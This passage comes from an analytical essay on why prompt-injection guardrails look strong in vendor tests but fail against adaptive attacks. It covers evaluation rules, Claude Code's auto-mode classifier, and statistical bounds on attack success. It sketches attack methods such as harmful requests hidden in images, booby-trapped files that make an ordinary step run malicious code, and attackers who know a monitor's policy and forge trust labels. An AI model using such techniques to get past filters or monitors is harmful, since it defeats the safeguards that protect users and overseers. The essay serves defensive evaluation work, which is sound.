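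Apruzzese and colleagues explain the gap between confidence and test results with economics. Attackers pick the working method that takes the least money and effort, and defenders deal with the most likely threats first. Researchers usually measure an attacker's effort by the number of queries sent, which can be misleading. In a 2021 contest to get past a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team needed 320 but submitted last, while the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their own expertise, so much of the effort was people's time, which query counts don't measure. Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed 88 papers on attacks against machine learning from leading security conferences. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none of those figures included labor.

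The same pattern seems to hold for language models. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's red team reports that basic techniques often work as well as gradient-based attacks, and sometimes better. According to *Attack Atlas* (2024), academics study elaborate attacks, while practitioners, who have limited budgets, worry more about attacks that are easy, likely and severe.

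This is a good reason not to worry much about gradients, but it doesn't rebut the recent experiments, because Nasr and colleagues got most of their results from a program that rewrites ordinary text and from people typing attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues are also careful about their slogan. They answer "We cannot prove it (yet)" on a slide that repeats the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

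Real attackers use simple methods, but that isn't reassuring if those methods work. In the logs that Cisco Talos analyzed, a plain claim of permission was often enough, and Prompt Guard barely hindered a stock attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The choice of attacker therefore doesn't explain the gap in these cases. If it did, guardrails would stop nearly everything that ordinary criminals try and fail only against search programs. A company can check its own case by replaying the attacks it has received, including those it discovered only later. If the filter stops almost all of them and an adaptive test still breaks it, the two sides probably just have different attackers in mind. A filter that misses many of them is weak against both ordinary criminals and search programs.

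### The filter or the system around it

Nasr and colleagues mostly tested one defense at a time, while a company may be thinking of all its defenses together. Apruzzese and colleagues describe how Facebook's spam detection combines several layers. The first layers block attacks at scale, such as floods of test messages. Every layer mixes machine learning with other techniques, and few events reach the last one, where deep learning is most useful. Because the verdict takes time and depends on several layers, a spammer can't easily tell which change to a message helped. Of the 88 papers Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed, 78 considered only deep learning. They say this is partly because outsiders can rarely get access to a complete system to test.

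The two sides may define a successful attack differently. Microsoft treats an injection as a vulnerability only if it affects security, for instance by leaking data or triggering an action the user didn't intend. It compares this to software protections that keep a memory bug from becoming a usable attack. An injection that makes an assistant add a silly sentence to a summary could therefore count as a success in a researcher's results but not as a vulnerability to Microsoft.

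Testing the whole system can also make the filter look more effective than it is, because the model behind it refuses many requests by itself. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) measured what share of refusals came from the filter. They put a text filter in front of two models that can also read images, and sent 100 harmful requests in each test. When the filter blocks a request, a fixed message replaces the model's answer, so they could count the filter's refusals and the model's separately.

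| What the filter read | Refused by the filter | Refused by the model | Filter's share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless placeholder, with the harmful request in an image | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The case in the last row can't occur in real use, because an attacker who disguises a request doesn't also send the plain version. It can occur in a test if the testing program has only one field for the prompt and passes the original request to the filter. The standard code for one defense had this flaw, and four other published testing programs had a similar gap. For that defense, the largest measured benefit fell from a 63-point drop in attack success to a 3-point drop, which was not statistically significant, when the defense saw only what an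 attacker would send.

When requests were hidden in images, one model with a text-only filter refused 91 of 100, and the same model with a filter that also reads images refused all 100. The text-only filter blocked none of the requests. The model itself refused the 91, so a buyer who saw only the totals could think the two systems were almost equally safe. On a more permissive model, 60% of the attacks succeeded with no filter, about the same share succeeded with either of two text-only filters, and 2% succeeded with the filter that reads images. A company that tested its text filter on the first model and later switched to the second would lose most of its protection, even though the filter hadn't changed.

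Ma and colleagues found the same problem in tests of agents. The stock attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defense, so any defense tested on that model with that attack gets a near-perfect score.

Few outsiders have checked whether such systems are safe as a whole, which a company can fairly say is all it cares about, whichever part stops the attacks. Excluding tests by Progent's own developers, *guardscope* (2026), published in November, counts only one adaptive test of a monitor that checks an agent's actions against a written policy. Narisetty and colleagues ran that test on Progent with a single attack template. *guardscope* also lists attacks in which the agent does harm without exceeding its authority. In one, the attacker learns private information by seeing which actions the system refuses. Narisetty and colleagues think the field now trusts these designs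 much as it trusted filters just before researchers broke those filters.

To separate the filter's effect from that of the rest of the system, the company can run the same adaptive attack on the complete product with the filter on and with it off, and measure the damage each time. If little damage occurs either way, the company has good reason for confidence, but not because of the filter. If the damage is serious both times, the company can't dismiss the laboratory results by saying that researchers tested the wrong thing.

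### What buyers and sellers reward

Sander Schulhoff organized HackAPrompt, a large prompt-injection contest, and co-authored the study by Nasr and colleagues. In *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, he blames the way companies buy guardrails. In his example, the head of security at a large company hears that prompt injection is a serious problem and contacts a vendor. The vendor runs an automated attack program on the company's models and shows that they can give customers bad advice or produce hate speech. The vendor then offers a guardrail that it says catches almost all attacks, and the company signs a large contract.

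Schulhoff argues that neither half of this pitch proves much. Attack programs find problems in every current model, so finding some in the customer's model doesn't reveal a weakness specific to that company. The guardrail looks good because the prompts in its test were written to attack other models. If the vendor ran its attack program on its own guardrail, he says, the guardrail would break too.

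He calls the example "somewhat speculative" and doesn't name a buyer or a contract. He reports that people in the industry complained to him about misleading tests and products that work well only in English, but that is secondhand. He also has a business interest, since he sells courses in AI red teaming, which more than 1,000 professionals have taken, and his team offers private red-teaming engagements and advice. But some of his advice goes against that interest. He tells most companies that jailbreaks and injections are not a concern for them, and that red teaming a model on its own makes sense only for the leading AI developers.

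Other testing companies make similar claims. Mindgard's *The Guardrail Credibility Gap* argues that buyers, who are still learning the subject, increasingly let vendors define what a good result is. Mindgard reports that several customers came to it after their guardrails detected far fewer attacks in use than the vendors had claimed. Customers who were happy with their guardrails would have had less reason to contact Mindgard, so these cases may not be typical. NSS Labs' *Why Enterprises Need a Better Way to Evaluate AI Security* asserts that most enterprises can't reliably tell whether the controls they buy work. NSS Labs tests security products, so it has a commercial interest in that claim.

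Spelda and Stritecky (2025), academics who study security, reach a related conclusion in *Security practices in AI development*. They argue that people accept developers' claims that general-purpose models are safe more because of visible routines of testing, fixing and announcing than because of anything the tools could guarantee. They compare the problem to software testing. Even a simple program has too many possible paths to test them all, so a statement about its overall reliability is a prediction from a sample and depends on assumptions about where the errors are. The same is true of a model's answers. Spelda and Stritecky write about model developers, but a detection rate on a product page could reassure buyers in much the same way.

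Researchers with nothing to sell made the same mistake, so sales incentives don't fully explain it. Several of the 12 defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke came from academics who had also relied on static tests or generic attacks. A low attack success rate helps academics publish, but that is a broader problem than the one Schulhoff describes. Commercial interest also doesn't always stop companies from publishing unfavorable results. Anthropic sells models and still publishes results from adaptive attacks that make them look vulnerable.

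If incentives are the main cause of the divergence, vendors will keep advertising static scores even after adaptive tests become cheap to run.

### The cost of adaptive testing

Adaptive tests have taken a lot of work, mainly because attacks on language models are hard to automate. A program can't change a word by a tiny amount, as it can a pixel, so according to Rando and colleagues, automated attacks search almost at random. Their target is often a stand-in goal, such as getting the model to begin its answer with "Sure". The human experts who outdid these programs in early 2025 used role play, long conversations and ordinary persuasion, which are hard to turn into something a program can optimize.

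Automated attacks and human testing both cost money. Nasr and colleagues note that GCG, a well-known gradient attack, takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to find a suffix of only 20 tokens. They also describe large-scale human testing as expensive, and some testers are much better than others. Developers often update commercial models without notice, so testers can't assume that last month's result still holds and have to pay to test again.

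Researchers limit adaptive testing for the same reason. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* ran static attacks on 420 cases but adaptive ones on only 40, because the full set would have been "prohibitively expensive". With 40 cases, a success rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. The paper also drew those 40 from cases already known to be vulnerable. A buyer may therefore find the large, tidy static test more convincing than the small, noisy adaptive one.

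However, cost is becoming a weaker excuse for not testing defenses with adaptive attacks. Ma and colleagues' automated attacker raised success rates against most of the defenses that had suppressed the stock attack. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained to attack other models, which had some success against every model it trained against. Its developers also tested it on an agent that runs a vending machine, taking orders and setting prices. They gave it a description of the agent and a simulation to practice on. It then attacked the real system and achieved all three of its goals, including making the agent order an item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents. The developers acknowledge that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

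Some failures would also have been inexpensive to find. Running AgentDojo's public attack against Prompt Guard takes no rare skill. Schulhoff's account also applies here, because a vendor that sells both an attack program and a guardrail already has what it needs to test the guardrail. If it hasn't run that test, or hasn't published the result, expense is probably not the reason.

If adaptive tests get cheaper over the next few years and vendors begin to publish the results, cost was probably the main obstacle. Schulhoff's explanation will look stronger if the tests get cheaper and the product pages stay the same.

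### Failures that never reach the buyer

The person who chose a defense may not find out when it fails. In *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) contrast language models with ordinary software, whose faults tend to have clear symptoms that engineers know how to trace. Attacks on a language model more often cause failures that depend on context and look like normal behavior.

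The paper proposes that companies log much more, including which documents a model retrieved, where each came from, and whether a tool that should return data has returned something worded as a command. These records could help investigators after an incident, for example by showing that one web page keeps turning up just before an agent misbehaves. But some of the proposed checks look for suspicious phrases, so an attacker who can word an injection to get past a filter could probably get past those checks too. This is a position paper and doesn't measure how many failures companies miss.

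Even when someone notices a failure, the news may not reach the person responsible for the defense. In the invented company above, the security team's dashboard would show almost 10,000 blocked attacks for the year, while the losses from the four or five targeted attacks that succeeded might be recorded as fraud in another department's budget. The head of security would see strong evidence that the filter works and little sign that the company lost $4.5 million to attacks that got past it.

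Large technology companies do hear about problems with their products. Microsoft says indirect prompt injection is one of the most common techniques in the AI vulnerabilities reported to it. Mindgard's customers also noticed that their products were underperforming. Lack of feedback therefore probably explains confidence better among companies that buy guardrails than among those that make them. It also doesn't easily explain why many survey respondents who presumably get little feedback were worried anyway.

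A company could test whether people stay confident in a filter because they don't hear about its failures. It would plant harmless injections in its own incoming documents without telling the security team, count how many of the successful ones the person responsible for the filter heard about, and ask how much that person trusted the filter before and after. If the person heard about every failure and remained just as confident, the confidence has some other cause.

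### Whether imperfect layers are worth having

Schulhoff concludes that guardrails don't protect companies and probably make them overconfident. In his contests, guardrails slowed people down a little but didn't deter them. He sees no point in guarding a simple chatbot that has no access to data or tools, because a user who wants harmful text can get it from another model. But he accepts that a narrow guardrail may be useful, for example to stop a chatbot from discussing competitors.

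Schulhoff calculates that the number of possible prompts for a model like GPT-5 has about a million zeros, so a filter that catches 99% of attacks still misses more than anyone could ever test. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the same would be true of a filter that missed one attack in a billion. How quickly an attacker can find a prompt that works matters more. The experiments by Nasr and colleagues are much better evidence on that, since their successful searches usually needed only a small part of the attempts allowed. The participants in Schulhoff's contest are also an imperfect guide to ordinary attackers, because they had come to break things and faced no penalty for trying. His essay also contains at least one technical mistake. In February 2026, he added a note saying that he had mischaracterized CaMeL and that the attack he described does not work against it.

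Apruzzese and colleagues, by contrast, think a defense that stops only attackers with limited knowledge is still valuable, because those attackers are more common. They assume that any attack will succeed with enough resources, so the purpose of a defense is to increase the resources an attack needs. In an IBM article, Crume calls the effort to stop misuse of AI models a losing battle but says this "doesn't mean that it's not worth fighting". Even the paper Schulhoff co-wrote calls detectors "useful—but limited", since they are easy to deploy and block some unsophisticated attacks.

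David C advises buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection and to prefer vendors who understand how their product reduces the risk. Some risk will remain whatever they buy, and he suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that can't tolerate that risk.

The dispute is mostly about how people behave once they have a filter. Nobody involved thinks a filter will reliably stop a determined attacker. In the invented company, the filter saves $1.49 million a year, so it is worth having if it costs less than that, including the cost of false alarms. But if the company trusts the filter so much that it gives its agent wider access to payments, each successful targeted attack could do more damage. If that damage rises by more than about a third, from $1 million to over $1.33 million, the company loses more than it would with no filter.

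Limiting the damage from attacks would help this company more than the filter does. If tighter permissions halved the cost of each targeted attack, the expected loss would fall to $3.5 million without the filter and $2.26 million with it. The filter would still be worthwhile, as long as the company didn't loosen the permissions because it had a filter.

Rando and colleagues raise a different worry about layers, which is that the more complicated and secret a system is, the harder it is for outsiders to test properly. They agree that complicated, partly secret defenses have protected users from harmful content, but a company that relies on them may make its product safer while making it harder for anyone to know how safe it is.

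Schulhoff warns that guardrails create false confidence but offers no measurements. Researchers could test this by comparing what companies allow their agents to do before and after installing a filter. If permissions usually stay the same, even a mediocre filter is probably a net benefit. If companies routinely give their agents more permissions once a filter is in place, Schulhoff's warning deserves more weight than any detection rate.

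## Evaluation rules that would narrow the gap

Researchers have proposed testing and reporting rules for guardrails that would make published scores a better guide to how products perform in use. Most of the rules would cost little to follow, because they involve publishing what vendors' testers already know. Adaptive attacks, independent testers and repeat tests cost much more, and would probably change the published scores most. Neither the main industry benchmark for jailbreaks nor the declaration that governments and AI companies signed in November 2026 requires all of these rules.

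### Saying what the test covered

A vendor should state its threat model, because a detection rate means little without knowing the attacker's goals, knowledge and resources. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines a threat model as a criterion for success, a mix of possible attacker goals, and the conditions attackers work under. An attack success rate then estimates the probability that an attacker working under those conditions achieves a goal drawn from that mix. Two products' rates are comparable only if they estimate the same kind of probability.

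Stating a threat model takes about a paragraph. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of defenses that screen inputs for jailbreaks, assumes an attacker who can only send queries, doesn't know which defense is in place, and uses public prompts without tuning them. This attacker is weak but suits the audit's purpose, because a defense that fails against off-the-shelf prompts is unlikely to withstand adaptive ones.

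A vendor could follow this rule honestly and still leave out every attack its product fails against. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) has checklists that make such omissions easier to spot. Developers use them to list the kinds of attack they assumed were out of scope for their defense, and to break down their results by kind of attack. Companies that build applications use them to list the kinds that could reach their own system and look for any that no available defense claims to cover. The recruiter's company might discover that the maker of its filter had excluded instructions split across several documents, which matters if applicants send both a CV and a cover letter.

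Vendors should also report how many distinct techniques they tried, because thousands of prompts may repeat a few tricks, as He and colleagues found when they built PIPETTE. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), from a consortium of companies and universities, organizes its attacks by technique. It describes 264 harmful requests and twelve techniques for disguising them. Combining every request with every technique would produce 3,168 prompts but test only twelve techniques. The benchmark sorts attacks into 17 mechanisms in eight categories and includes tests of at least one mechanism from each category. Sorting attacks takes some labor and judgment, and a list of categories can only include attacks that somebody has already thought of.

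### Letting the attacker adapt

Letting testers study the defense would do the most to stop people from mistaking resistance to old attacks for resistance to new ones. Nasr and colleagues ask AI companies to give human testers the details of every defense in the system. They advise academics to spend some time trying to break their own defenses by hand, then release the code and an easy way for others to attack them.

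A single benchmark can mislead even if the attacker adapts. *PIArena* (2026), which presents a shared platform for testing prompt-injection defenses, reports that defenses effective on one benchmark often fail on others. It recommends testing on several benchmarks, with attackers who revise their attempts in response to the defense.

Testing defenses that restrict an agent's actions requires different attacks than testing filters. Narisetty and colleagues propose that the attacker should know the policy. Besides optimizing text against the monitor, the attacker would try to forge the labels that mark text as trusted, persuade the user to approve an action, and infer private information from what the policy blocks. Testers would also record how many ordinary tasks the agent still completes and how often it asks for approval, since a defense that asks about every action may score well while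 leaving the decisions to a user tired of answering requests.

Vendors may object that this attacker knows more than any real one. If so, they can also publish a second result for an attacker who doesn't know the design. In the MELON experiment, the two results would have shown a buyer that secrecy helped only a little.

### Reporting attempts and cost

Evaluations should also report the number of attempts behind each success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a study that reported an 89% success rate for its own jailbreak method and 31% for GCG, the gradient attack. The new method generated 392 answers to each request and submitted the most promising one, while GCG got a single answer. With 392 tries, even a 1% chance per try gives about a 98% chance of at least one success, so the higher rate may reflect the number of attempts more than the quality of the method.

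They then tested how well repetition alone would work. They sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, undisguised, 50 times each, with the model's randomness set high. For 83% of the requests, the grader counted at least one answer as a success. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model, though with a different grader.

Vendors should publish a curve showing the share of attack goals achieved after one attempt, ten, a hundred and so on, along with the money and working hours spent. Anthropic's system cards already give results by number of attempts. Drawing the curve takes little work if testers keep detailed logs, but without them it is hard to reconstruct later.

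The curve applies only to the attacker that produced it, so a vendor should identify that attacker, whether human or automated. This would keep buyers from comparing curves from different attackers.

### Checking the graders by hand

Suppose an attack succeeds with probability *α*, and an automated grader recognizes a share *t* of the successes but wrongly counts a share *f* of the failures as successes. On average, the reported success rate will be *tα* + *f*(1 − *α*). If *α* is 1%, *t* is 90% and *f* is 5%, the reported rate is about 5.9%, and most of the reported successes are grading errors. A grader that misses many successes would instead make a weak defense look strong.

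A grader's overall accuracy doesn't show whether its mistakes distort a comparison between systems. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the grader judges about 80% of the answers from each correctly. Yet the expected measured success rates are 60% for one system and 46% for the other, because the grader makes different kinds of mistakes on their answers. Evaluators therefore need to check a sample of the grader's decisions for each system and each attack method.

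Evaluators also need to check that the test's requests are harmful. The 160 "harmful" requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten requests about politics, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering seven would be borderline, and answering two would be fine. Some of the 83% above was therefore probably harmless.

Hand-checking is slow, can require expertise in subjects such as chemistry, and doesn't remove disagreement about what counts as harm. Maple and colleagues reduce the room for disagreement by scoring whether an answer treats the harmful act as acceptable separately from whether it gives usable help, since an answer can condemn a crime and still explain how to commit it. Their human raters agreed more often than expected. Their automated graders tended to call safe answers unsafe, and Maple and colleagues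 had to leave one of the twelve techniques out of the results because the graders couldn't handle it.

### Testing the product that people will use

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users to approve many of its actions. In "auto mode", a classifier reviews the actions instead and blocks those that look destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes several kinds of test, which together show what evaluating a whole product requires.

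The most useful comparison is between a guardrail and what it replaces, which for auto mode is manual approval. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own projects, but the difference is large. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker, because people who choose auto mode may do different work.

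Results like these apply to one configuration, and realistic environments are expensive to build. Testers also have to decide how far an attack must get to count as a success. Maple and colleagues point to WASP, a benchmark for web agents, which separately counts attacks that divert the agent from its task and attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. Reporting both numbers would help settle the disagreement between researchers who count any injected action and companies that count only damage.

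Running the test with the guardrail on and off shows how much the guardrail contributes. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, ran 720 prompt-injection attempts against each of three Claude models, and none succeeded in auto mode. With auto mode and the other safeguards off, only 0.09% succeeded on average, so the models themselves accounted for nearly all of the resistance in this test.

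False positives are best measured on real traffic, which contains ambiguous requests that a curated benchmark lacks. According to *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Anthropic reported that on production traffic auto mode had a false positive rate of 0.4% and missed 17% of the actions it should have blocked. However, somebody has to label the traffic, and customers may not want a vendor to read it.

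False positives annoy people, and they can also block a model's attempt to stop an attack. Willison (2026) describes runs by the security researcher Johann Rehberger in which Claude noticed that it had started a malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* also supports the case for independent testers. It evaluated auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported, partly because auto mode didn't monitor file edits. The tasks were harder than ordinary traffic, which probably explains some of the difference. But a company that designs both the product and the test can easily overlook a flaw like an unmonitored route.

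Independent testing is expensive, and a tester who depends on the vendor for future contracts isn't fully independent. Letting the tester choose the attacks and publish the failures without the vendor's permission would help.

### Testing again after a change

*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) recommends repeating red-team exercises, especially after a structural change to the application. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested Anthropic's auto mode twice. Apollo shared a set of attacks that had got past auto mode, Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo tested it again with attacks Anthropic had never seen. Auto mode caught about half of the attacks it had missed before, but it missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Retesting only the earlier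 failures would have made the fix look better than it was.

Vendors release changes faster than anyone can run a full adaptive test. Trajectory Labs had also tested OpenAI's Codex, but OpenAI released a new version of its permission system about a week before Anthropic published the comparison. A workable compromise would be to rerun all stored attacks after every change and pay for new adaptive attacks when the model, the filter or the agent's permissions change.

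### What a clean result proves

If an attack succeeds with probability *p* in each independent trial, the chance of seeing no successes in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or close to 3/*n* when *n* is large (the "rule of three"). After 0 successes in 300 trials, the upper bound is about 1%.

Even that rate may be too high if the attacker is persistent. To show that an attacker with 100 independent attempts has less than a 5% chance of succeeding, the success rate per attempt would have to be below about 0.05%. Showing this would take around 5,800 trials without a success.

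The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. Trajectory Labs ran each of 72 scenarios ten times against each Claude model, and all 720 attempts per model failed. Treating those attempts as independent gives an upper bound of 0.4%. But if an attack that fails once nearly always fails again, the repeats add little information, and the bound is closer to 4%.

In an adaptive test, attempts that build on one another aren't independent. If an attacker makes 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios and never succeeds, the test has 40 trials, not 8,000. The 95% upper confidence bound is then about 7%, and it applies to the share of similar scenarios in which this attacker would succeed within 200 attempts.

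A larger sample of the same kind of attack doesn't show how well a defense handles other kinds. On 26 August 2026, less than three weeks after Anthropic published the result of 0 in 720, Rehberger published an attack on one of the same models, Opus 5, in auto mode. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that the attack worked in three of five runs, and that two versions of a variant worked in three and four of five. Three successes in five runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%, but even 15% is far above the 4% bound.

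The two results don't contradict each other, because they involved different kinds of attack. Trajectory Labs had used prompt injections optimized against an older model, Opus 4.7. Willison at first discussed Rehberger's attack as a prompt injection too, but later added a correction, because the model never obeyed a planted instruction. The attacker had prepared the files so that an ordinary-looking step ran malicious code. When Anthropic announced its result, Willison had asked for more independent confirmation and doubted that auto mode could stop attacks through malicious software packages. The 3/*n* bound holds only for attacks like those in the test, and attackers can try others.

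### Secrecy, overfitting and small companies

A vendor can explain its filter to hired testers under a confidentiality agreement without telling the public anything. This addresses part of the most common objection to these rules, which is that disclosure helps attackers. Publishing attacks that work is riskier, especially against downloadable models, which nobody can patch centrally. Nasr and colleagues accept that their attack program could be misused, but think keeping it secret would be more dangerous, because companies would keep deploying defenses that only appear robust.

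MLCommons publishes its scoring rules, the graders' error rates and an overall result for each system, but shares its prompts and code only with authorized auditors. Because nobody can take back a published result, it considers the worst realistic harm before releasing anything. It also withholds each system's results for particular hazards until it can give proper margins of error. This caution makes sense for questions about weapons but is harder to justify for a hiring tool, where the worst harm may be that someone gets an interview they didn't deserve. It also leaves the public dependent on whoever has seen the evidence.

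Developers can also overfit to adaptive benchmarks. A vendor could train its filter until a particular attack program fails, but the filter might still be weak against other attackers. Nasr and colleagues therefore warn developers not to treat the paper's automated attacks as a target. Keeping attacks secret only partly solves the problem. MLCommons hides its attacks, but it took the 264 underlying requests from a public practice set, so developers may already have trained on them. It plans to switch to private requests. Using new attackers as well as new attacks in each round would probably work better, though it makes scores harder to compare from year to year.

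The cost of testing is a problem for small companies. Srivastava and colleagues describe manual red teaming as slow, expensive and hard to do often. But a company that buys a filter doesn't have to repeat the vendor's tests. The vendor can spread the cost of one serious adaptive test across all its customers. Each customer can then check what is specific to its own system, mainly false alarms and what its agent is allowed to do. Shared platforms such as *PIArena* reduce the setup work.

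A company that can't afford even this can still reduce the damage an attack could do. Rehberger recommends running coding agents in an isolated environment, restricting their network access and keeping passwords and keys out of their reach. None of these steps requires a red team.

Small vendors have a stronger complaint, since a strict testing requirement could leave the market to large firms. It would help to match the attack budget to the possible damage, so that a filter for a recipe chatbot doesn't need the same test as one that protects payments.

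### The same product described in two ways

Consider an invented filter called CVShield, which checks CVs for hidden instructions. Its maker would usually advertise it like this:

> CVShield stops 99% of prompt injection attacks with industry-leading accuracy, protecting your hiring tools from the top risk on the OWASP list.

Under the rules above, the claim might read:

> CVShield 4.2 checks CVs before an AI hiring assistant reads them. In September 2026, an outside firm attacked the filter and the assistant together. Its testers knew how CVShield worked and could see whether it had blocked a CV, but not its confidence score. They had 200 attempts at each of 60 scoring tasks. They inflated the candidate's score in 3 tasks on the first attempt, 12 within ten attempts and 33 within 200. Without CVShield, they did so in 9, 27 and 48. Two hundred attempts cost about $8 in computing and took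 a tester half an hour. The successful attacks used seven techniques. In 60 other tasks, the testers tried to make the assistant send an email without a person's approval. They never succeeded, but the success rate for similar attacks could be as high as 5%. The assistant's own code enforces the approval step, with or without CVShield. CVShield wrongly flagged 0.6% of 20,000 genuine CVs from four customers. Two people checked every successful attack and a sample of the failures by hand. The tests did not cover images, languages other than English, or instructions split across documents. The vendor paid for the tests but could not block publication. The results apply to this version at its default setting. The vendor will test again if the filter, the model or the assistant's permissions change.

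Both claims could be true of the same product. The longer claim gives an employer a reason to buy the filter, which cut the share of tasks in which a persistent attacker succeeded from 80% to 55%, and also a reason to have a person read the shortlisted CVs. But a vendor that published the longer claim would be competing with rivals that advertise 99%, so few vendors are likely to publish one unless someone requires all of them to.

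### What current instruments require

The MLCommons benchmark follows some of the rules closely and leaves others out. The Paris Call for AI safety and security, which nine governments and nine companies signed on 9 November 2026, is a set of broad commitments. The last column suggests who is best placed to enforce each rule:

| Rule | MLCommons benchmark | Paris Call | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
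| State the threat model | Yes | Developers disclose limitations and known risks | Buyers, conferences |
| Let testers know the defense and adapt | No, known attacks in single messages | Internal red teaming, method not specified | Conferences, large buyers |
| Report success by attempts and cost | No | No | Buyers, conferences |
| Report false positives on realistic traffic | No, but advises comparing capability scores | No | Buyers |
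| Measure harm in the whole system | Harmful text only, no agents | No specific measure | Insurers, buyers |
| Count distinct techniques | Yes | No | Conferences |
| Check graders by hand | Yes, but their error rate is above target | No | Conferences |
| Use independent testers | MLCommons runs the test, and auditors can see the evidence | Yes, with qualifications | Regulators, insurers |
| Retest after every change | No | Continuous risk management, no retesting rule | Buyers, regulators |

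The first full MLCommons results show why the missing rules matter. Across eight downloadable models, 11.08% of responses to ordinary harmful requests were unsafe, compared with 18.65% under attack. The increase averaged about 21 percentage points for the three smaller models, which implies that the five larger ones barely changed on average. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. Maple and colleagues say this could reflect real robustness, failure to understand the disguised requests, grading errors, or a tendency to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak. Measuring the false positive rate on harmless role play would help identify that tendency, and an adaptive attack would test whether the robustness is real.

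The Paris Call, published by Government.nl as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits its signatories to a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models. They also agree to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could include red-teaming protocols and stress-test results. This could lower costs for small companies.

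The agreement's commitment to independent testing is limited. One passage promises "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation", but developers commit to it only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistent with existing arrangements. The commitments also apply to developers of advanced models, so a company that sells only a separate filter could fall outside them. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the agreement is too weak.

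Other guidance is more useful for designing a system than for judging a product. OWASP and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warn that some injections will get through, but a vendor can accept this and still publish only a static score. NIST's taxonomy helps testers name the attacks they tried, which is a first step toward following the rule about counting techniques.

### Who could enforce the rules

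Buyers can act soonest, because they can ask questions before they sign a contract. *Researchers broke every AI defense they tested*, a VentureBeat article prompted by the work of Nasr and colleagues, suggests seven:

1. How often do adaptive attackers get past the product?
2. How does it detect attacks spread over several messages?
3. How does it handle encoded text?
4. Does it filter outputs as well as inputs?
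5. How does it keep track of context during a conversation?
6. How does the vendor test against attackers who understand the defense?
7. How quickly does the vendor respond to new kinds of attack?

The questions about adaptive and informed attackers are the best, though a buyer should add "within how many attempts?" Most of the others are about features, and a product can have every feature and still be easy to beat. None of the seven questions is about false positives. The article also advises buyers to reject any product that keeps no memory between messages, which is good advice for a chatbot but not necessarily for a filter that checks one CV at a time. A fast response to new attacks is useful only if the vendor also checks that the fix works on unseen attacks.

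NSS Labs' *AI security beyond the model* also offers questions and evaluation criteria, but NSS Labs developed it with F5, AWS and Microsoft, so vendors helped to write the questions. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for delivery dates and reference customers when a vendor describes a planned feature as if it already existed. He also suggests checking whether their organization already owns the capability under another name.

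A large buyer can put the answers into the contract, for example by requiring a new test after each major release and a right to cancel if the results get much worse. It can also measure false positives better than the vendor can, because it has its own traffic. A small company has much less bargaining power and will mostly depend on the terms larger customers get.

Insurers would have a reason to care about damage anywhere in the system, since they would pay for it. They could offer cheaper cover to companies that limit their agents' permissions and pay for independent tests. But setting that discount requires data on losses, and existing incident records are a poor guide to how often injections succeed.

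Conferences can refuse papers that test a defense only on old attacks. This rule would have applied to several of the defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke, but it wouldn't cover commercial products released without a paper. Reviewers would also have to judge how hard the designers tried to break their own defense, as the history of image-recognition defenses shows.

Regulators are slower, but only they can require every vendor to give independent testers access, even if its customers never ask for it. They could also let testers report failures to them confidentially, so that a vendor couldn't hide a bad result from everyone on the grounds that publishing it would help attackers.
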